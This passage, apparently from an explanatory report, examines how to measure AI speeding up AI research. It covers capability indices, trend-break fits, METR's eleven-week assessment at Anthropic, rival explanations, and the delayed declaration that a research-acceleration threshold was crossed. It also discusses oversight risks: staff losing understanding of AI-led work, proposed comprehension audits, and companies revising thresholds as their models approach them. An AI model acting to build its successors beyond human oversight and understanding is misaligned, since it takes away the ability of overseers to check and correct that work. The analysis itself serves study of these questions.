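The shares also move for other reasons. In August 2026, OpenAI required its Astra model to run in more secure research environments. Within a week, Astra-class models' computing power fell by 59% in the training work OpenAI analysed, and increased use by other models offset about 85% of the drop. The total alone would not have revealed this shift, and someone looking only at the Astra figures might have thought that research had slowed sharply.

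Headcount is a poor early signal. While AI still needs direction, researchers become more valuable because each can direct more agents, so the company may hire more researchers. If research staff fell for reasons other than a funding problem or a change of strategy, people had probably become dispensable some time before. A widening gap between the most and least productive researchers might appear earlier, but research performance is hard to measure.

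Permissions are different because they change on a known date. A company has to decide whether agents may alter production code, start a training run or deploy a model without human approval. A record of these permissions would show when people formally gave up each decision. They may have given it up in practice earlier, for example if a manager was approving every request without reading it.

### Metrics without limits

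As Bodkin and colleagues note, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has tied these metrics to limits, and a suitable limit would be hard to choose. A limit on the share of work that AI leads would apply even to a company whose research had barely sped up, and a limit on the amount of code would mostly encourage people to write less of it. When a metric passes a fixed value, the company could still run a test that takes more resources, such as the trial without agents described earlier.

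More data may not settle what the figures mean. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. Participants with strong views mostly fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress toward a high degree of automation, and the other expected slower progress that would level off much earlier. The groups make different assumptions about how AI research works, so new evidence may not resolve their disagreement.

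Suppose the share of work that Claude leads rises from 26% to 60%. People who expect an explosion would see it as more than halfway there. People who expect a plateau would say that AI took over the easiest 60% first and that the remaining tasks will limit the pace of research. Both groups could have predicted the rise. Figures on the tasks people still do would better distinguish the two views, especially if each group predicted beforehand which tasks AI would take over in the next year, and when. Toner and colleagues still favour collecting more indicators, and note that most of the current evidence comes from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Giving outsiders access helps only in part. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it.

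Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, a limit that doesn't depend on measuring the pace. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research and question the team responsible, much as in an oral examination. Without using AI to produce answers, the team would have to explain how the work was designed, what the code does and how they reached their conclusions. They wouldn't have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, because that is beyond current science. If the team failed, the company would have to pause the release of anything that depends on the work until the team could explain it. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its right to release.

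A modest number of audits could reveal a widespread problem. If the responsible people didn't understand a quarter of the company's research, 17 randomly chosen audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one example. If they didn't understand 5% of it, the company would need 90 audits for the same chance. These figures assume that auditors recognise every failure of understanding they examine. No company has yet tried the method.

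Such an audit could reveal that staff no longer understand the research even if its pace is unchanged, a case that Anthropic's current wording does not cover. But it would not detect that AI had doubled the pace of progress if the team still understood all its work.

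## How can faster AI progress be measured and traced to its cause?

Anthropic's threshold for AI research depends on how fast AI capabilities are improving and on whether automation is a substantial cause. METR investigated both inside the company in autumn 2026 and concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The evidence for a speed-up is good, but estimates of its size depend on how analysts score models and fit the trend, and most of the evidence about its cause is not public.

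### Combining many benchmarks into one score

A capability index can track progress for longer than a single benchmark, because newer benchmarks take over as older ones saturate. The best known is Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates both the pupils' ability and the questions' difficulty from the same set of answers.

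If a model has capability *C* and a benchmark has difficulty *D*, the expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))),

where *α* measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best reproduce all the known scores. Models don't all have to take the same tests, as long as there is enough overlap. Suppose model A scores 50% on an old benchmark, while model B scores 88% on the old one and 50% on a new one. If *α* is 1 for both benchmarks, B is two units more capable than A, and the new benchmark is two units harder than the old one. The formula then predicts that A would score 12% on the new benchmark, even if nobody has run that test.

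The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. For example, adding 100 to every capability and difficulty score changes none of the predictions. Epoch therefore fixes the scale by assigning fixed scores to two reference models. The choice of scale doesn't affect whether the rate of progress has doubled, because the ratio of two rates is the same in any unit.

The shape of the curve fitted to the scores affects whether progress appears to accelerate. With *α* at 1, a rise from 50% to 73% and a rise from 95% to 98% each count as one unit of capability. Another curve might fit the scores about as well but stretch part of the scale, so that progress that looks steady on one scale could look like an acceleration on the other. For example, a steady rise in the ECI corresponds to a steady doubling time for METR's time horizon, so the same progress is a straight line in index points and a steepening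 curve in hours. Analysts who call progress "twice as fast" mean that the index gains twice as many points a year, and they have to assume that equal steps on the index are equal steps in capability.

Anthropic calculates its own version, the AECI, which also covers models it hasn't released. This gives a more current picture of the company's progress, but outsiders can't rerun the tests on those models.

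### Fitting a trend break to a few models

To look for an acceleration, analysts often fit two straight lines that meet at a break date *τ*:

index = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × max(0, *t* − *τ*).

The index rises by *b* points a year before the break and by *b* + *c* afterwards, so progress has sped up by a factor of (*b* + *c*)/*b*. The analysts try many break dates and keep the one that fits best. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so a fair comparison has to penalise the two-line model for its extra parameters. Searching also selects the date that makes the break look largest, so a significance test that treats the date as known in advance will exaggerate the evidence for a break.

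Epoch AI's estimates of an earlier acceleration varied with the method and the benchmark. One analysis found that the highest ECI score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Non-reasoning models had improved by 6 points a year, so the ratio is 2.3. Another analysis looked only at dates and found that progress sped up by a factor of 1.9 in April 2024. When Epoch AI compared four measures of progress, the one based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark showed no acceleration. In that test, models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, which may not be the kind of work that recent training has focused on.

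A single company also has few models to fit. If measurement noise has a standard deviation σ, the standard error of a slope is σ / √Σ(*t* − *t̄*)², where *t̄* is the average release date. Six models spread evenly over a year, with noise of 2 points, give a standard error of 2.4 points a year. If the old slope were exactly 14 points a year and the new one were measured at 28, the 95% interval for the acceleration would run from about 1.7 to 2.3 times. If the six models were spread evenly over six months, it would run from about 1.3 to 2.7 times. In practice, the old slope and the break date are also uncertain.

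Models released close together may share the same strengths and flaws, so each adds less information than an independent model would. Two of the internal models on METR's chart have the same dates as public ones. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a set of posts that refit the chart, suggests that each pair is two versions of one underlying model.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published its assessment on November 5, 2026. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams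 Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also saw staff surveys but did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

Bot Mutiny gives these estimates of how much faster Anthropic's models have improved since October 2025:

| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| AECI, METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
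| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The overall judgement compares the present pace with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. The 95% interval for the ratio between them is well above 1, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance if METR's main model is right. But the interval doesn't cover uncertainty about the model, and under one alternative model there is almost no acceleration. None of the estimates can show that the pace has doubled rather than risen by half.

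METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 probably overstates the acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make the comparison with them misleading.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's narrower finding concerns well-specified tasks, and METR considers the link to broader real-world ability uncertain. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated. Under the formula above, if a few faulty questions lower a true score of 98% to 95%, the effect is as large as a drop from 73% to 50%.

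METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It thinks other factors probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025, but is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, but researchers told METR about early signs that it soon might.

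The figure of 80% affects whether Anthropic has met its own condition, because the policy requires double the fastest past pace or double the pace expected without AI's help, whichever is higher. If the pace has risen from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the rise, it would have been 1.2 without AI, and the condition would require 2.4. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had met the condition, which follows if the baseline is Anthropic's past pace. (Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.) METR's estimates are too rough to distinguish 2 from 2.4, and Anthropic may also count progress that it expects but has not yet seen.

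Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. METR quotes Anthropic as saying that the information could speed up other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of what might hold research back. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not settle whether the figure is right.

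METR also disclosed some limits on its independence. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities before METR reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

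### A jump, a slow start or a new training method

Critics have mostly accepted METR's data and questioned what caused the pattern.

One possibility is that progress sped up in a single jump with Claude Mythos, a new and more capable series of models. Anthropic's own trend line through Claude Opus 4.6 rose by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, which is about five months of extra progress. Opus 4.7 came out later but was only 1 point above it, so models outside the Mythos series seemed at first to be improving at the old pace.

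A one-time jump can look like an acceleration for a while. If the old pace of 13.6 points a year had continued, with a single jump of 5.8 points as the only change, the average pace would look 1.9 times as fast over six months, 1.4 times over a year, and 1.2 times over two years. A fitted line could give a somewhat higher figure, depending on when the jump came, but a jump of this size would be unlikely to produce METR's 1.9 after a year.

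Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that a jump could explain the results of the public models alone, but not those of the internal ones. Including the newest internal models raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. Refits by dprkay suggest a mixture of a jump and faster progress, since a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 to 1.69 times the old one also fits METR's chart well. On this reading, progress was about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and has only recently reached double the old rate.

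The recent Opus models complicate this, because dprkay finds them improving by almost 35 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. They can't keep that up for long without overtaking Mythos. They may be catching up because Anthropic can now train them on Mythos's outputs, which would be a temporary gain.

The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, as METR notes. On its chart the index now rises by about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier pace of about 15. If Anthropic's normal pace was 20 points a year and a temporary problem held it back, the true acceleration is a factor of 1.45.

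The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raises a more specific objection in a comment added after METR's assessment to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of short posts. The comment argues that OpenAI's acceleration explains why the whole industry's pace roughly doubled in 2024, since Anthropic's models showed no such change at the time. Anthropic's models sped up in late 2025, and that change is visible in the ordinary ECI. Each company has therefore sped up once, by about a factor of two. The usual explanation for OpenAI's acceleration is large-scale reinforcement learning, which trains a model to reason by rewarding successful attempts. On this view, Anthropic may have got the same benefit later.

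This is the strongest rival explanation, partly because METR accepts that other factors probably helped start the acceleration. METR argues that AI now sustains it. But OpenAI's history shows that a faster pace can last without much help from AI. The ECI frontier kept rising in a straight line for more than a year after September 2024, when agents were still poor at research. One of the Anthropic researchers METR quotes also favoured an explanation other than AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

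The timing complicates this argument, though, because Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before the break. The argument holds only if Anthropic scaled up this kind of training much later than it began using it. Only Anthropic and METR know whether that happened.

Another objection, from *Grendel1209's Shortform* (Grendel1209, 2026), is that OpenAI should be getting a similar boost if AI has really doubled Anthropic's pace, because OpenAI's models are not far behind. OpenAI's researchers have increased their use of AI about tenfold since July, yet the number of experiments per researcher has almost levelled off. This is weak evidence against METR's conclusion. Experiments need computing power, so their number may stay flat even if AI helps researchers choose better ones.

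### From a doubled pace to faster researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. In Anthropic's example of doubling, computing power and algorithms each contribute a factor of three in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the pace, it grows 81-fold. If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms must provide the remaining factor of 27, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one year.

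The required speed-up depends on how much of normal progress comes from computing power. If *s* is its share, measured in logarithms, algorithmic progress must speed up by

(2 − *s*) / (1 − *s*).

This gives 2.5 when the share is a third, 3 when it is a half (as in Anthropic's example) and 4 when it is two thirds. Cotra puts the required speed-up at about 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the overall acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain. The calculation also assumes that index points track the logarithm of effective compute, so that twice as many points a year means twice as many normal years of progress.

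Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, which gives labour a weight of 0.5. Under that assumption, the pace of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so making it 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. The table shows how the labour needed changes with the weight.

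| Speed-up in algorithmic progress | Labour needed at weight 0.4 | At weight 0.5 | At weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5.7 times | 4 times | 3.2 times |
| 2.5 times | 9.9 times | 6.3 times | 4.6 times |
| 3 times | 15.6 times | 9 times | 6.2 times |

In the earlier calculation from Anthropic's code record, the pace doubled when researchers worked 3.5 times as fast. That calculation used a weight of 0.55 but left out the steady contribution of larger training runs. With that contribution included, algorithmic progress has to triple for the overall pace to double, and researchers would have to work about 7.4 times as fast. The staff's median estimate in March 2026 was four times, which would leave Anthropic well short of a doubling.

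The square-root rule also assumes that extra labour can always partly make up for limited computing power. If the two are instead poor substitutes, with equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, even unlimited labour would only double the pace of algorithmic progress. A threefold speed-up would require more computing power for experiments. So if AI did double Anthropic's overall pace, either researchers can get by with fewer experiments fairly easily, or AI is also making better use of the computing power they have.

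The labour estimate also depends heavily on how much of the speed-up is due to AI. In METR's figures, the pace of progress is 1.2 without AI and 2 with it. Using Anthropic's even split, algorithmic progress would be 1.4 times as fast as before without AI and 3 times as fast with it. AI would then have sped it up by a factor of 2.1, which takes 4.6 times as much labour, instead of the nine times needed if AI caused the whole threefold speed-up.

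Cotra's last step raises the estimate again, because research gets harder as people use up the easier ideas, and faster progress uses them up sooner. Suppose that in a normal year the combined input of labour and computing power must grow 1.5-fold to keep algorithms advancing at the same rate. If algorithms advance 2.5 times as fast, the required input grows about 2.8-fold a year (1.5^2.5), while hiring and new computers still increase it only 1.5-fold. After six months, research needs about 36% more input than hiring and new computers supply, and AI has to provide the difference. Doing so through labour alone means multiplying labour by a further 1.8, so the uplift has to rise from about 6 to about 11. The figure of 1.5 is invented, but similar reasoning leads Cotra to suggest an uplift of around ten, with a wide margin of error. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no strong diminishing returns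 that would stop further acceleration. If research is getting harder only slowly, this adjustment should be smaller.

Cotra notes that a tenfold uplift fits informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who now put theirs at about twelvefold. These reports are only modest support, because people may mean different things by the number. A researcher who says "twelve times" may be thinking only of how quickly a project gets built. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a strict definition. Under a fourfold uplift, the company would be equally happy to keep its AI or to lose all of it and have every technical employee able to work four hours for each hour that passes. That covers meetings, reading and thinking as well as coding. The post, from April 2026, described even a fourfold uplift as very unlikely at the time.

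Other evidence suggests a large uplift but doesn't confirm a tenfold one. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that the eightfold rise in Anthropic's code implies a more than twofold uplift from coding agents alone, if the new code is as useful as the old. Others at METR disagree.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment that avoids self-reports. Researchers had eight hours to make a training script run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours of their own work, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Nobody worked without AI, so the experiment measures only the gain from one model to the next. A tenfold uplift from Fable 5 would imply an uplift of about 5.6 from Opus 4.6, which seems high for a model from February 2026. AI helps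 most on tasks with a clear measure of success, as this one had, so the gain between the two models may be smaller for research as a whole.

Cotra's assumptions can also convert a labour uplift into an overall pace of progress. If computing power and algorithms contribute equally and labour has a weight of 0.5, an uplift of *U* makes progress (1 + √*U*)/2 times as fast, before allowing for research getting harder. An uplift of three gives 1.4, which is METR's estimate with all developers included. An uplift of four gives 1.5, and one of twelve gives 2.2. All three results are within METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9, so we can't tell from the index which uplift is right.

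### A second signal from OpenAI's training data

OpenAI has published a measure of progress that doesn't depend on benchmarks. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Its loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the piece of text that came next. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and at 60% the loss falls to 0.51. Perplexity, another common measure, is *e* raised to the power of the loss.

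In November 2026, OpenAI reported the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two joined lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Steady growth in computing power would normally make the loss fall more slowly over time, because each further tenfold increase tends to lower the loss by less than the one before.

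The two signals come from different companies and use different data, so a flaw in the AECI can't explain both. But loss captures only part of a model's capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss, although their capability scores were 127 and 149. At 14 points a year, that gap is more than a year and a half of progress, and much of it came from reinforcement learning. A sevenfold change in the loss trend therefore doesn't mean that progress is seven times as fast.

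The old trend was also unusually flat. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, though they were released almost three years apart. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then solved the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this view, the sharp fall in loss may reflect ordinary human research that had accumulated before a training run succeeded.

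By rough arithmetic, a backlog alone could explain the sevenfold change. Suppose researchers made progress at a constant pace, but none of it reached OpenAI's models for 24 of the 39 months before the trend broke in February 2026. The models then gained only 15 months' worth of progress in 39 months, or 0.38 times the normal pace. If they gained the missing two years' worth during the next nine months, on top of nine months of normal progress, they improved at 3.7 times the normal pace. That is a more than ninefold speedup, although the underlying pace never changed. A complete two-year standstill is an extreme assumption, since OpenAI released a larger model, GPT-4.5, in that time. But even a partial backlog would account for much of the sevenfold change.

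The measurement may also be unreliable. OpenAI's GPT-4o splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and the published figures may not correct for this. The set of test code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

OpenAI's loss shows a break in trend, but its scores on the ECI and a similar index, the MCI, do not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a possible explanation that METR researchers published on December 5: models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers, so a better base model need not raise the final score by as much as its loss suggests. Until someone tests this hypothesis, the loss data are good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved quickly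 in 2026, but weak evidence that its finished models did or that AI caused the improvement.

### Data that could separate the explanations

The rival accounts of Anthropic's acceleration make different predictions, although some of the differences will take another year or more to show.

| Explanation | What the AECI should do next | Most useful data |
|---|---|---|
| One jump with Mythos | Return to the old slope | Scores of successive models of similar size |
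| Unusually slow baseline | Stay on the new slope | Older models retested on the same benchmarks |
| Later start of large-scale reasoning training | Stay straight, then slow when this training is hard to expand further | Computing power used for reinforcement learning, by date |
| AI speeding up research | Keep getting steeper if the uplift grows faster than research gets harder | Algorithmic progress by date, and trials in which some teams work without AI |

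The explanations can also be true together, and a straight line would fit two of them. Splitting the gains by stage of training would help distinguish them sooner. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, December 2026) includes Anthropic's own pretraining loss curve. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses that this loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. That is a drawback when loss is used as a limit, but it helps here because it separates pretraining gains from later ones. If reasoning training caused the break of late 2025, the AECI should have sped up at that point without a matching change in pretraining loss. A break in both would count against nostalgebraist's explanation, though it wouldn't show whether AI or people had improved the pretraining.

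Dates can also rule out some causes. An early version of Mythos Preview existed by March 2026, so it can't have started an acceleration in October 2025. New research methods take time to reach a finished model, and dprkay guesses that the lag for pretraining is three to six months. So if AI started the acceleration, it was probably the models that Anthropic's staff were using in the spring and summer of 2025. In METR's trial that year, AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced programmers down.

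The most direct test would be to give some research teams the newest model and others an older one or none, for long enough to compare their finished results. METR's pilot did this with two models for eight hours. Research that feeds into a new model takes months, and a company competing with others has little reason to deprive its teams of their best tools for that long. It could instead delay access for randomly chosen teams by a few weeks each time a new model is ready. This would disrupt research less and show how much each generation adds, but it would miss benefits that take longer than the delay to appear.

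## Who declares that a level has been crossed, and how has that gone?

Evidence of a crossing leads to stronger safeguards only once somebody declares that the trigger condition has been met. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the company itself decides. In 2025, both acted on biological risk before they knew whether their models had reached the level. Anthropic was slower on AI research, declaring that threshold met on November 10, 2026, almost four months after the date by which METR thinks its models had plausibly crossed it.

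### Declaring a level that nobody could rule out

In May 2025 Anthropic activated a stronger set of safeguards, called ASL-3, for Claude Opus 4. They are mainly meant to stop people with modest resources and expertise from making chemical or biological weapons, and they include classifiers that block dangerous content. Anthropic activated them because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had reached the capability level that requires them, though it had not determined that the model had done so. It had ruled this out for every earlier model.

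OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks. The company rated the agent High for biological and chemical risk, while acknowledging in its documentation that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

In both decisions, the companies applied safeguards because they lacked evidence that the model was safe, rather than waiting for evidence that it was dangerous. METR's time horizons give an idea of how much earlier this makes a company act. Suppose the critical level is a horizon of 12 hours. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 2.8 to 12 hours, so a company that has to rule the level out must act on this model. A company that waits for proof that the level has been crossed can hold off until the bottom of the interval reaches 12 hours. That takes 2.1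 more doublings, or about six months at three months per doubling.

Whether safeguards require proof of danger or the company has to prove safety matters more when measurement is poor. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings, or 11 months of progress. If safeguards require proof of danger, bad tests delay them, so the company has little reason to improve its tests. Making the company prove safety means that bad tests bring the safeguards forward, which gives it a reason to improve them, since better tests might spare it the cost of the safeguards.

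Developers can more easily act on the possibility that a level has been crossed when the safeguards are affordable. Anthropic could introduce ASL-3 safeguards unilaterally and at reasonable cost, but it doubts it can do the same for higher levels. It cites a RAND report which found that protecting model weights against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. A precautionary declaration is also less persuasive to others. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a level would help it convince governments and competitors to act, but found that its own uncertainty weakened its case.

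For AI research, Anthropic's current wording treats the level as reached only if the company determines that progress has doubled or that it expects progress to double. Being unable to rule this out is not enough. In February 2026 the company admitted that it was increasingly difficult to rule out the entry-level threshold it had at the time. Under the standard it had applied to biological risk, that difficulty was close to a reason to act.

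### What was public and what was not

The table follows Anthropic's AI research threshold through 2026. Some of what was private on each date has since come out, mostly through METR.

| Date | Public | Known inside Anthropic, or to METR |
|---|---|---|
| February 10 | Opus 4.6 has not crossed the entry-level threshold, but ruling this out is getting harder | Details of the staff survey behind this judgement |
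| July 15 | No new assessment | Staff are using Model 2, which is more capable than any public Claude model |
| August 14 | AI has sped up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2" | The central estimate is just under 2, and the true figure may be higher |
| Late September | Progress is at least 1.5 times as fast | Scores of unreleased models, which METR is examining |
| October 26 | Anthropic may recognise an acceleration only afterwards | This has already happened |
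| November 2 | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold | The forecasts behind this statement |
| November 5 | METR finds it plausible that the July models had crossed the threshold | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |
| November 10 | Anthropic has met the threshold, judging by what it expects | Which future models it has in mind, and how much faster it expects progress to be |

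The August statement comes from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers models up to July 15. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that the company had become less confident that progress had not doubled, because its best internal benchmarks were barely keeping up with its models.

The private version was less certain still, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "not yet by a factor of 2", which would also be true of 1.2.

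The next public estimates were lower. Mowshowitz reports a figure of at least 1.5 from the system card (the documentation Anthropic publishes with a new model) for Claude Opus 5.5, and about 1.7 from the card for a Haiku model. METR's figure in November was 1.9. The rise across these three figures can't be used to date the crossing, because they measure different things and one indicator was already at 1.97 in July. The first figure is a minimum, the second comes from a trend through public models, and the third comes from a trend that includes internal ones.

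The clearest statements came from the prospectus that Anthropic filed as it prepared to sell shares to the public, which US companies must file to describe the risks to investors. Zinner compared three versions filed within 15 days. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On November 2, it added that it had "in the past not identified" such an acceleration until afterwards. Outsiders have less data on Anthropic's research than the company does, so they had little chance of noticing an acceleration that it missed at the time.

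In the November 2 version, Anthropic also added that it might soon meet the threshold, although it had not designated any current model as exceeding it. According to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026), Anthropic also added that it had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if this became technically possible.

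Eight days later, Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which contains the declaration. Anthropic based the declaration on forecasts and its general pace of progress, not on the performance of current models. The day before the filing, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider this model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, since the system card assesses a single model and the declaration concerns the direction of the company's research. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

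### Which threshold METR meant

In its review of the August report, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that "they had crossed their early warning threshold". METR meant the doubling of progress in Anthropic's policy, which is why it mattered that the indicator stood at 1.97. Anthropic has no separate, lower alarm for AI research. The threshold can also be crossed by replacing all research staff, but that was not close even in November, according to the Mythos 5.2 system card.

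Although a crossing was considered plausible, Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed by July 15. One reason for doubt is that Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI caused the 2025 speed-up, though it thought its models had been a key factor in keeping the faster trend going. If AI didn't cause the initial speed-up, some of the faster pace may belong in the baseline, and progress would have to be faster still to count as doubled.

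Cotra's view on November 6 that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold doesn't contradict METR's review, because Cotra was writing about the pace up to October and METR was reviewing models from July. The threshold probably hadn't been crossed in July, but it could have been by autumn.

If we treat the crossing as a period, it had begun by July 15 at the latest, because well-informed judges no longer all agreed that the level was still ahead. It had not clearly ended by November 10, since Anthropic was still relying on forecasts. The detection delay could therefore have been anywhere from zero to 118 days or more. If progress was twice as fast throughout, those 118 days brought almost eight months of progress at the old pace.

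### Where the time went

Part of the delay came from the reporting schedule. The August report appeared 30 days after the last date it covered, so it would not have included a crossing on July 16. Anthropic could then have waited up to six months to publish the next risk report, seven months after the crossing. System cards can fill the gap, but only when Anthropic releases a model.

Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic staff used Model 2 heavily for writing software, generating training data and other engineering tasks, but that the company had no plan to release it. Someone who watched only public releases would have missed a model that was already helping to build its successors. METR avoided this problem in its November assessment by dating internal models from the day most employees got access to them.

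Even people who knew Model 2's score on the capability index might have underestimated the model. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, or about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic built it for internal work and didn't bother with general skills. If so, a broad index can understate progress in the skills that matter most for AI research.

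Secrecy added to the delay. Anthropic's policy lets the company redact risk reports for legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. Anthropic redacted METR's assessment for fear of helping competitors. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa quotes METR as finding that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

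Anthropic's reason justifies withholding research methods, because publishing evidence that reveals them could help competitors accelerate too and worsen the danger the threshold is meant to address. But that reason doesn't cover the size of the acceleration, since a competitor can't learn a training method from the number 1.97. METR published that figure in November in a review that Anthropic had the right to redact, so Anthropic could probably have published it in August.

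Anthropic also judges itself. Faster research is good news for investors, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as making AI that improves AI the core of the business plan. At the proposed price of $70 to $78 a share, Anthropic's own part of the offering would raise about $56 billion to $62.5 billion. The company therefore had reasons both to advertise an acceleration and to play down its dangers. Securities law gave it a reason to disclose those dangers, because investors can sue a company whose prospectus leaves out an important risk. This may be why the declaration appeared first in a stock-market filing. Readers might not expect a safety warning there, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, lists the new safety text of November 2 after the quarter's revenue, its loss and $895.4 billion in computing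 commitments.

The remaining cause is that Anthropic kept revising the threshold as its models approached it. The stricter July wording took effect one week before the end of the period the August report covers. Anthropic points to the ambiguity of levels set in advance. It also argues that it could have kept its old promises by defining the higher safeguards loosely enough to meet easily, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

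Mowshowitz accepts that companies must sometimes be able to relax their rules, because they won't write strict rules if they can never loosen them. But he thinks a company should need much stronger grounds to change a rule just as it is about to apply, and should honour a threshold even when it believes that a crossing "should not count". He now expects AI companies to find a way around any threshold that a seemingly harmless model crosses, and to treat an obviously risky model as having crossed one even when it technically hasn't. This would be tolerable if the companies always judged the risk correctly, but written thresholds were meant to avoid relying on their judgement.

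### Outside reviewers

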